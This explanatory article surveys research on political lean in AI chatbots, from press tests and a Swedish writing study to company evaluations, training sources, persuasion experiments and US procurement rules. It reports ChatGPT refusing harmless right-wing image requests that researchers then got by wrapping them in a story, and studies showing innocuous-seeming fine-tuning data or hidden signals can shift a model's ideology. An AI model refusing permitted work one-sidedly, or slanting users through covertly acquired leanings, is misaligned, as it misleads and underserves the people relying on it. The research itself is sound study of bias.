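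GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in a single answer. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

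The *Post* asked every model each question five times and had another AI model classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts that objection to the test. Its author reran the experiment on two of the models, loosening the conditions step by step:

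| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That excludes, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, on which most Republicans would reject the answer the *Post* counted as right-leaning.

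A 30-word limit is rather like a forced choice, because it leaves room for little more than one argument. Another instruction told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, although the differences were within the margin of error. Westwood's team had used the same instructions with a longer limit, so the criticism of the word "essay" applies to their results too.

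However, an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rated the overall direction of the answers in the last row, they placed 67% of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's as even-handed and 16% as centre-left. The *Post*'s 80% therefore greatly exaggerates how one-sided GPT-5.5 is when it can answer at length, but the model still has a milder left-leaning preference.

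### Writing tasks for a Swedish election

A team led by Chalmers University of Technology used tasks that were even less like a questionnaire. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. Most of the proposals came from three voting advice applications, which also supplied the parties' positions. The 77 writing tasks came from a collection that draws on real users' requests, and included essays, speeches, press releases and social media posts. Each pairing of a proposal and a task had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 prompts across the six models.

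Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five grades, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with a separate category for refusals. A check by human coders is still unfinished. To place a model on an issue, the researchers gave the grades values from +2 to −2 and averaged them over the neutral prompts. On a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against:

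(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The Left Party's position was +2, so Grok was 2.46 points away from it. The Social Democrats' was −2, a distance of 1.54. Averaging such distances over the 97 issues on which every party had a position gives the following (four of the eight parties, from left to right):

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
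|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. It supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five averaged almost exactly zero.

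Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence of centrism, but the distances only weakly support that. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the table fall within that range. A perfectly balanced model would also look closest to whichever party had the most positions of −1 or +1.

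The wording of the prompts is a second difficulty. The researchers' example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites agreement. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite directions. A model that mildly supports every proposal it writes about will take the left's position on some issues and the right's on others, and may end up in the middle for that reason alone. The comparison between models is more reliable because all six had the same prompts. Grok was to the right of the others on both gender proposals, and a habit of agreeing can't explain this because it opposed one and supported the other.

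### Why the American and Swedish results differ

Newer models alone don't explain the difference, because both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. In the *Post*'s test, DeepSeek was nearly as one-sided as GPT-5.5, but in the Swedish test it was about equally far from the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

The tasks explain part of the difference. The *Post* asked what should happen and limited replies to 30 words, whereas the Swedish prompts asked for a piece of writing and left room for several hundred words. GPT's balanced Swedish texts are consistent with the LessWrong replication, in which GPT-5.5 presented both sides far more often after the limits were removed.

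The political centre also differs between countries. Support for single-payer health care counts as left-leaning in the United States, but Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state, and Bruinsma and colleagues describe its politics as generally further left. They point out that in a similar American set-up, all the models leaned towards the Democrats rather than the Republicans, so writing tasks alone do not remove the lean. The same text can be left of centre in the United States and unremarkable in Sweden. Grok fits this pattern, since it was to the right of the other models in both tests but still left-leaning on balance by the *Post*'s American standard.

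Neither test asked the models for voting advice. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen (2026) reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when a user asks whom to vote for. So a chatbot may write balanced essays about policy and still give a partisan answer to a direct question.

### How the companies test themselves

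OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own tests, and both define bias as unequal treatment rather than a position on a left-right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. It penalised answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully, or refused to answer without good reason.

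OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The overall score doesn't show which way an answer leaned, because the grader penalises slant in either direction.

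The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This does not contradict the *Post*, because most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of the political ones could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%. The evaluation began with American English and leaves out answers that rely on web search.

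Anthropic instead gives a model two matching requests from opposite sides, such as one for a case in favour of Democratic health policy and one for the Republican equivalent. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as grader, checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and equally well argued:

| Model | Even-handedness |
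|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which ask for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. A high score also does not show how a model answers when the user takes no side, since a chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one by default. Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning model in Hall's late-summer survey, only months before Grok 4 scored 96% here.

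Hall objects to companies grading themselves, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the result. Anthropic also tried other graders, and GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between humans in a similar exercise. But agreement between two AI models doesn't show that either model's ratings match people's, and Hall reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans.

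The newer figures are less specific. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the document released with the models, describes their results on "bias and integrity", a category broader than politics, as generally similar to those of earlier models.

Anthropic's 2025 test scored single replies to short prompts, and the Swedish study also used isolated requests. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have a long conversation as context, including hints about the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence about the user's party could change the answers substantially. Chalmers University of Technology says the Swedish team plans to study the effect of chat history next.

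## Where does the lean come from, and whose values should a chatbot reflect?

The main possible sources of the lean are the text a base model learns from, the people and instructions that guide fine-tuning, and training answers written by other chatbots.

### The training text

Many people attribute the lean to the internet text that models are trained on. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Elon Musk and others accuse of leaning left. But we can't tell how far this text moves a model just from knowing that some of it leans left.

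Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained each model further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news articles or Reddit posts, then gave it the Political Compass Test. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in that direction. Left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa from +2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 points after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 after news articles.

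So political text can shift a model's political leaning, but this doesn't show that ordinary web text pushes it left. The 14 models that Feng and colleagues tested fell in all four quarters of the political compass. The older BERT family was more authoritarian than the GPT family, perhaps because BERT was trained largely on books and GPT on the more liberal web. The researchers didn't test that explanation, and the two families differ in other ways too.

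Base models offer a more direct check on whether the lean comes from web text, but Rozado's gave too many unusable answers to settle the matter. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, avoided that problem by measuring the probability a model assigned to each answer in US opinion polls. They found that base models came closest to the views of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. If web text alone made chatbots left-liberal, base models should have come closest to the views of liberals.

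A model that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers will look fairly close to any group whose members disagree with one another. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, matched every ideological group better than the much larger davinci did, which suggests that some of the match reflects this even spread rather than moderation.

### Raters and instructions

OpenAI's fine-tuned models, by contrast, gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious Americans. OpenAI had reported a similar profile for the workers who rated answers for an earlier model. They were mostly young, many had degrees, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial products are not public, so the resemblance is only suggestive. A fine-tuned model from AI21 Labs gave answers close to those of the company's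 base models, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect.

Reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning, provide more evidence. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, examined three public reward models trained on human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning statements on the same topics. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from such a model could pick up the lean even if nobody intended it.

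In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. According to Brookings, a new version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

Even then, the results did not fully match what the owner wanted. When Brookings tested Grok later that year, the chatbot had moved right on the Political Compass Test but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew quiz. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets and still scored left of centre on both tests. A left-leaning score is therefore poor evidence that a company wanted one. Rating guidelines, hidden instructions or internal messages would be much better evidence.

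### Answers written by other chatbots

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger one, which could spread a lean between companies. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that language models can transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they generate. Because of this risk, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write the training answers for an OpenAI model, so that the two models came from different families.

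The content of training answers can matter more than which model wrote them, however. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to generate some of the training answers for RightWingGPT, which still moved right. The evidence shows that a lean could spread through training on another model's answers, but not how much of the lean in commercial chatbots came from this.

### A political shift from music and office advice

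Graham and colleagues tested whether narrow, respectable-looking data could change a model's politics. They had Claude answer each of 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They also built two sets of 100 questions about musical taste, one with answers that favoured country music and the other with answers that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. All the data passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

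The effects spread well beyond economics and music to topics such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), right-leaning economics moved answers on unrelated topics by −0.19 on average, and left-leaning economics moved them by +0.17. Just 50 answers of workplace advice, written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, moved answers on unrelated topics by +0.15.

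The three researchers also used the Political Compass Test and the same edition of the Wahl-O-Mat that Hartmann and colleagues had given to ChatGPT:

| Fine-tuning data | Economic score | Social score | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 | Greens, 86.1% |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 | Greens, 74.6% |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 | Greens, 77.8% |
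| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 | Socialists, 92.7% |
| Right-coded music | +3.38 | +6.10 | Nationalists, 88.8% |
| Left-coded music | −9.63 | −8.82 | Socialists, 92.1% |

The balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly further right on the compass than the right-leaning ones did. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Or training on any dry economics may weaken the model's default lean. Either way, we can't attribute the whole move from −8.38 to −4.00 to right-wing content. Comparing the left and right versions is fairer because both answered the same questions. They ended up 6 points apart on the economic axis and nearly 3 on the social axis.

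The music result is the most striking, but the data was not a random sample of musical opinion. The researchers had chosen the answers, which looked harmless, to follow a cultural divide between conservative and progressive Americans. One right-coded answer recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

A developer could therefore shift a chatbot's politics while trying only to give it a tone or a speciality. It is unclear whether this happened at OpenAI or Google, because commercial fine-tuning uses far more varied data. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of generic material, the leftward shift fell by about half and the rightward shift mostly disappeared. The effects were also smaller on Google's Gemma 3.

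### Does training for accuracy push a model left?

A chatbot might also lean left because the facts favour the left on some disputed questions. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets that included science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models still gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones.

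The models strongly preferred left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions. On taxes, they preferred right-leaning ones. There is a large body of scientific evidence on climate change, but whether unions deserve more power is partly a question of values, so the models had evidently learned something besides accuracy.

It is unclear what causes the lean. Fulay and colleagues checked whether word patterns in the training data could explain it, and found that they might in one of the four training sets but not in the others. The test statements are another possible cause. GPT-3.5 wrote all 13,855 pairs of them, and it may have made the left-leaning statements sound more like a textbook. The experiment links training for accuracy to a left lean in these models, but it doesn't show that left-wing views are more accurate.

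### Which Americans do the models resemble?

Alignment is the effort to make AI act on intended values, which raises the question of whose values those should be. Santurkar and colleagues measured whose opinions nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs already matched. They compared each model's answers to 1,498 Pew questions, on subjects from guns to family life, with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the people's, so 1 means identical answers.

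These are the scores for one base model and one fine-tuned model:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The fine-tuned model was closest to liberals, but it matched every group less well than the base model did. This was mainly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, almost a caricature of liberal opinion. On religion, however, it was closer to conservatives.

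Each of the 60 groups was more representative of the American public than any of the nine models. The models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons especially badly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the model still matched some groups better than others.

In 2025, Motoki and colleagues tested GPT-4's answers as an "average American" and found that they matched the left's answers more closely than the real average American's do. But the real average was also closer to the left than to the right on the Pew questions they used, so a chatbot that copied the public perfectly would still look somewhat left-leaning.

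They also had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the survey's themes from average, left-wing and right-wing perspectives. The "average" text was closer to the left-wing one on most themes, but closer to the right-wing one on US military supremacy. When they asked for images, ChatGPT refused some of the right-wing versions and none of the left-wing ones. They got the refused images by putting the request inside a story, and found nothing apparently offensive in them.

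### Can a slanted chatbot change minds?

A chatbot's political lean matters more because chatbots can influence users' political views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

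Those chatbots had instructions to persuade. An answer about housing policy that happens to lean left probably has a weaker effect, so the figures are better evidence of the effect a company could have deliberately than of the effect default answers have now.

### Four answers to "whose values?"

OpenAI and Anthropic broadly want their chatbots to stay out of partisan disputes. Brookings also suggests more refusals and more context on political questions. The case for staying out is that nobody elected these companies, their users disagree about politics, and a chatbot that gives the arguments without a verdict leaves the decision to the user. But Santurkar and colleagues point out that even a refusal conveys an opinion. Someone also has to decide which questions are open to debate, and a chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people.

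Motoki and colleagues come closest to saying that a chatbot should reflect the population's views. They treat a gap between ChatGPT and the average American as misalignment, and they fear that this gap will distort public debate. An advantage of their approach is that it compares chatbots with a representative survey, which no company controls. Santurkar and colleagues warn against making such a match the goal, because the chatbot would also reproduce the public's prejudices. A single answer also can't represent the views of a public that splits 55 to 45.

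A third view is that a chatbot should follow the evidence even when it favours one side. The Trump administration's "truth-seeking" rule commits the administration to this view on paper. Treating a true claim and a false one as equals misinforms people, whichever party prefers the false one. But most political disputes also involve values. Research might establish how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not how many job losses are acceptable.

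Chatbots that adapt to each user are easier to find than arguments for building them. Gab built Arya for people who want conservative answers, much as a newspaper serves its readers, and people tend to prefer chatbots that share their beliefs. Santurkar and colleagues think such adaptation could be useful in personalised products, but they don't endorse it as a general rule because it could create echo chambers and deepen polarisation. It would also mean deliberately designing chatbots to be sycophantic, which is usually considered a fault.

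How a chatbot should answer depends on the question. It should follow the evidence on whether a vaccine is safe. I expect far more agreement that it should leave the verdict to the user when the question is whether abortion should be legal than when it is about vaccine safety.

### What the US government means by neutral

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

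Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a partisan speech on request. Because this part of the rule covers only intentional encoding, a lean that came from web text, raters or a narrow set of training examples may not break it.

The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing guidance in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, but the guidance sets no test or passing score. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. If a seller refuses to correct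 a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the seller must then pay for removing the system.

Companies objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed its own contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that said its members cannot "guarantee model neutrality" when they resell or run someone else's model. The GSA still issued a clause around 1 October, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

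The Pentagon followed on 20 October with contract templates that its buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House principles is mandatory.

Critics fear that a government could use such rules to tilt chatbots toward its own views. Brookings argues that the administration is promoting conservative values in the name of neutrality. The order gives these critics some grounds for concern. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its examples include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" but nothing associated with the right, though a later government could choose different examples.

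However, the order tells officials to avoid being too prescriptive and lets companies meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their chatbots' instructions and test results. The budget office also dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle. The order's effect depends largely on how officials use their discretion, because a company with a large federal contract may change its chatbot to avoid a dispute.

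In Brookings's 2025 tests, Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right. Those tests came too early to show whether the 2026 contract terms have had any effect.
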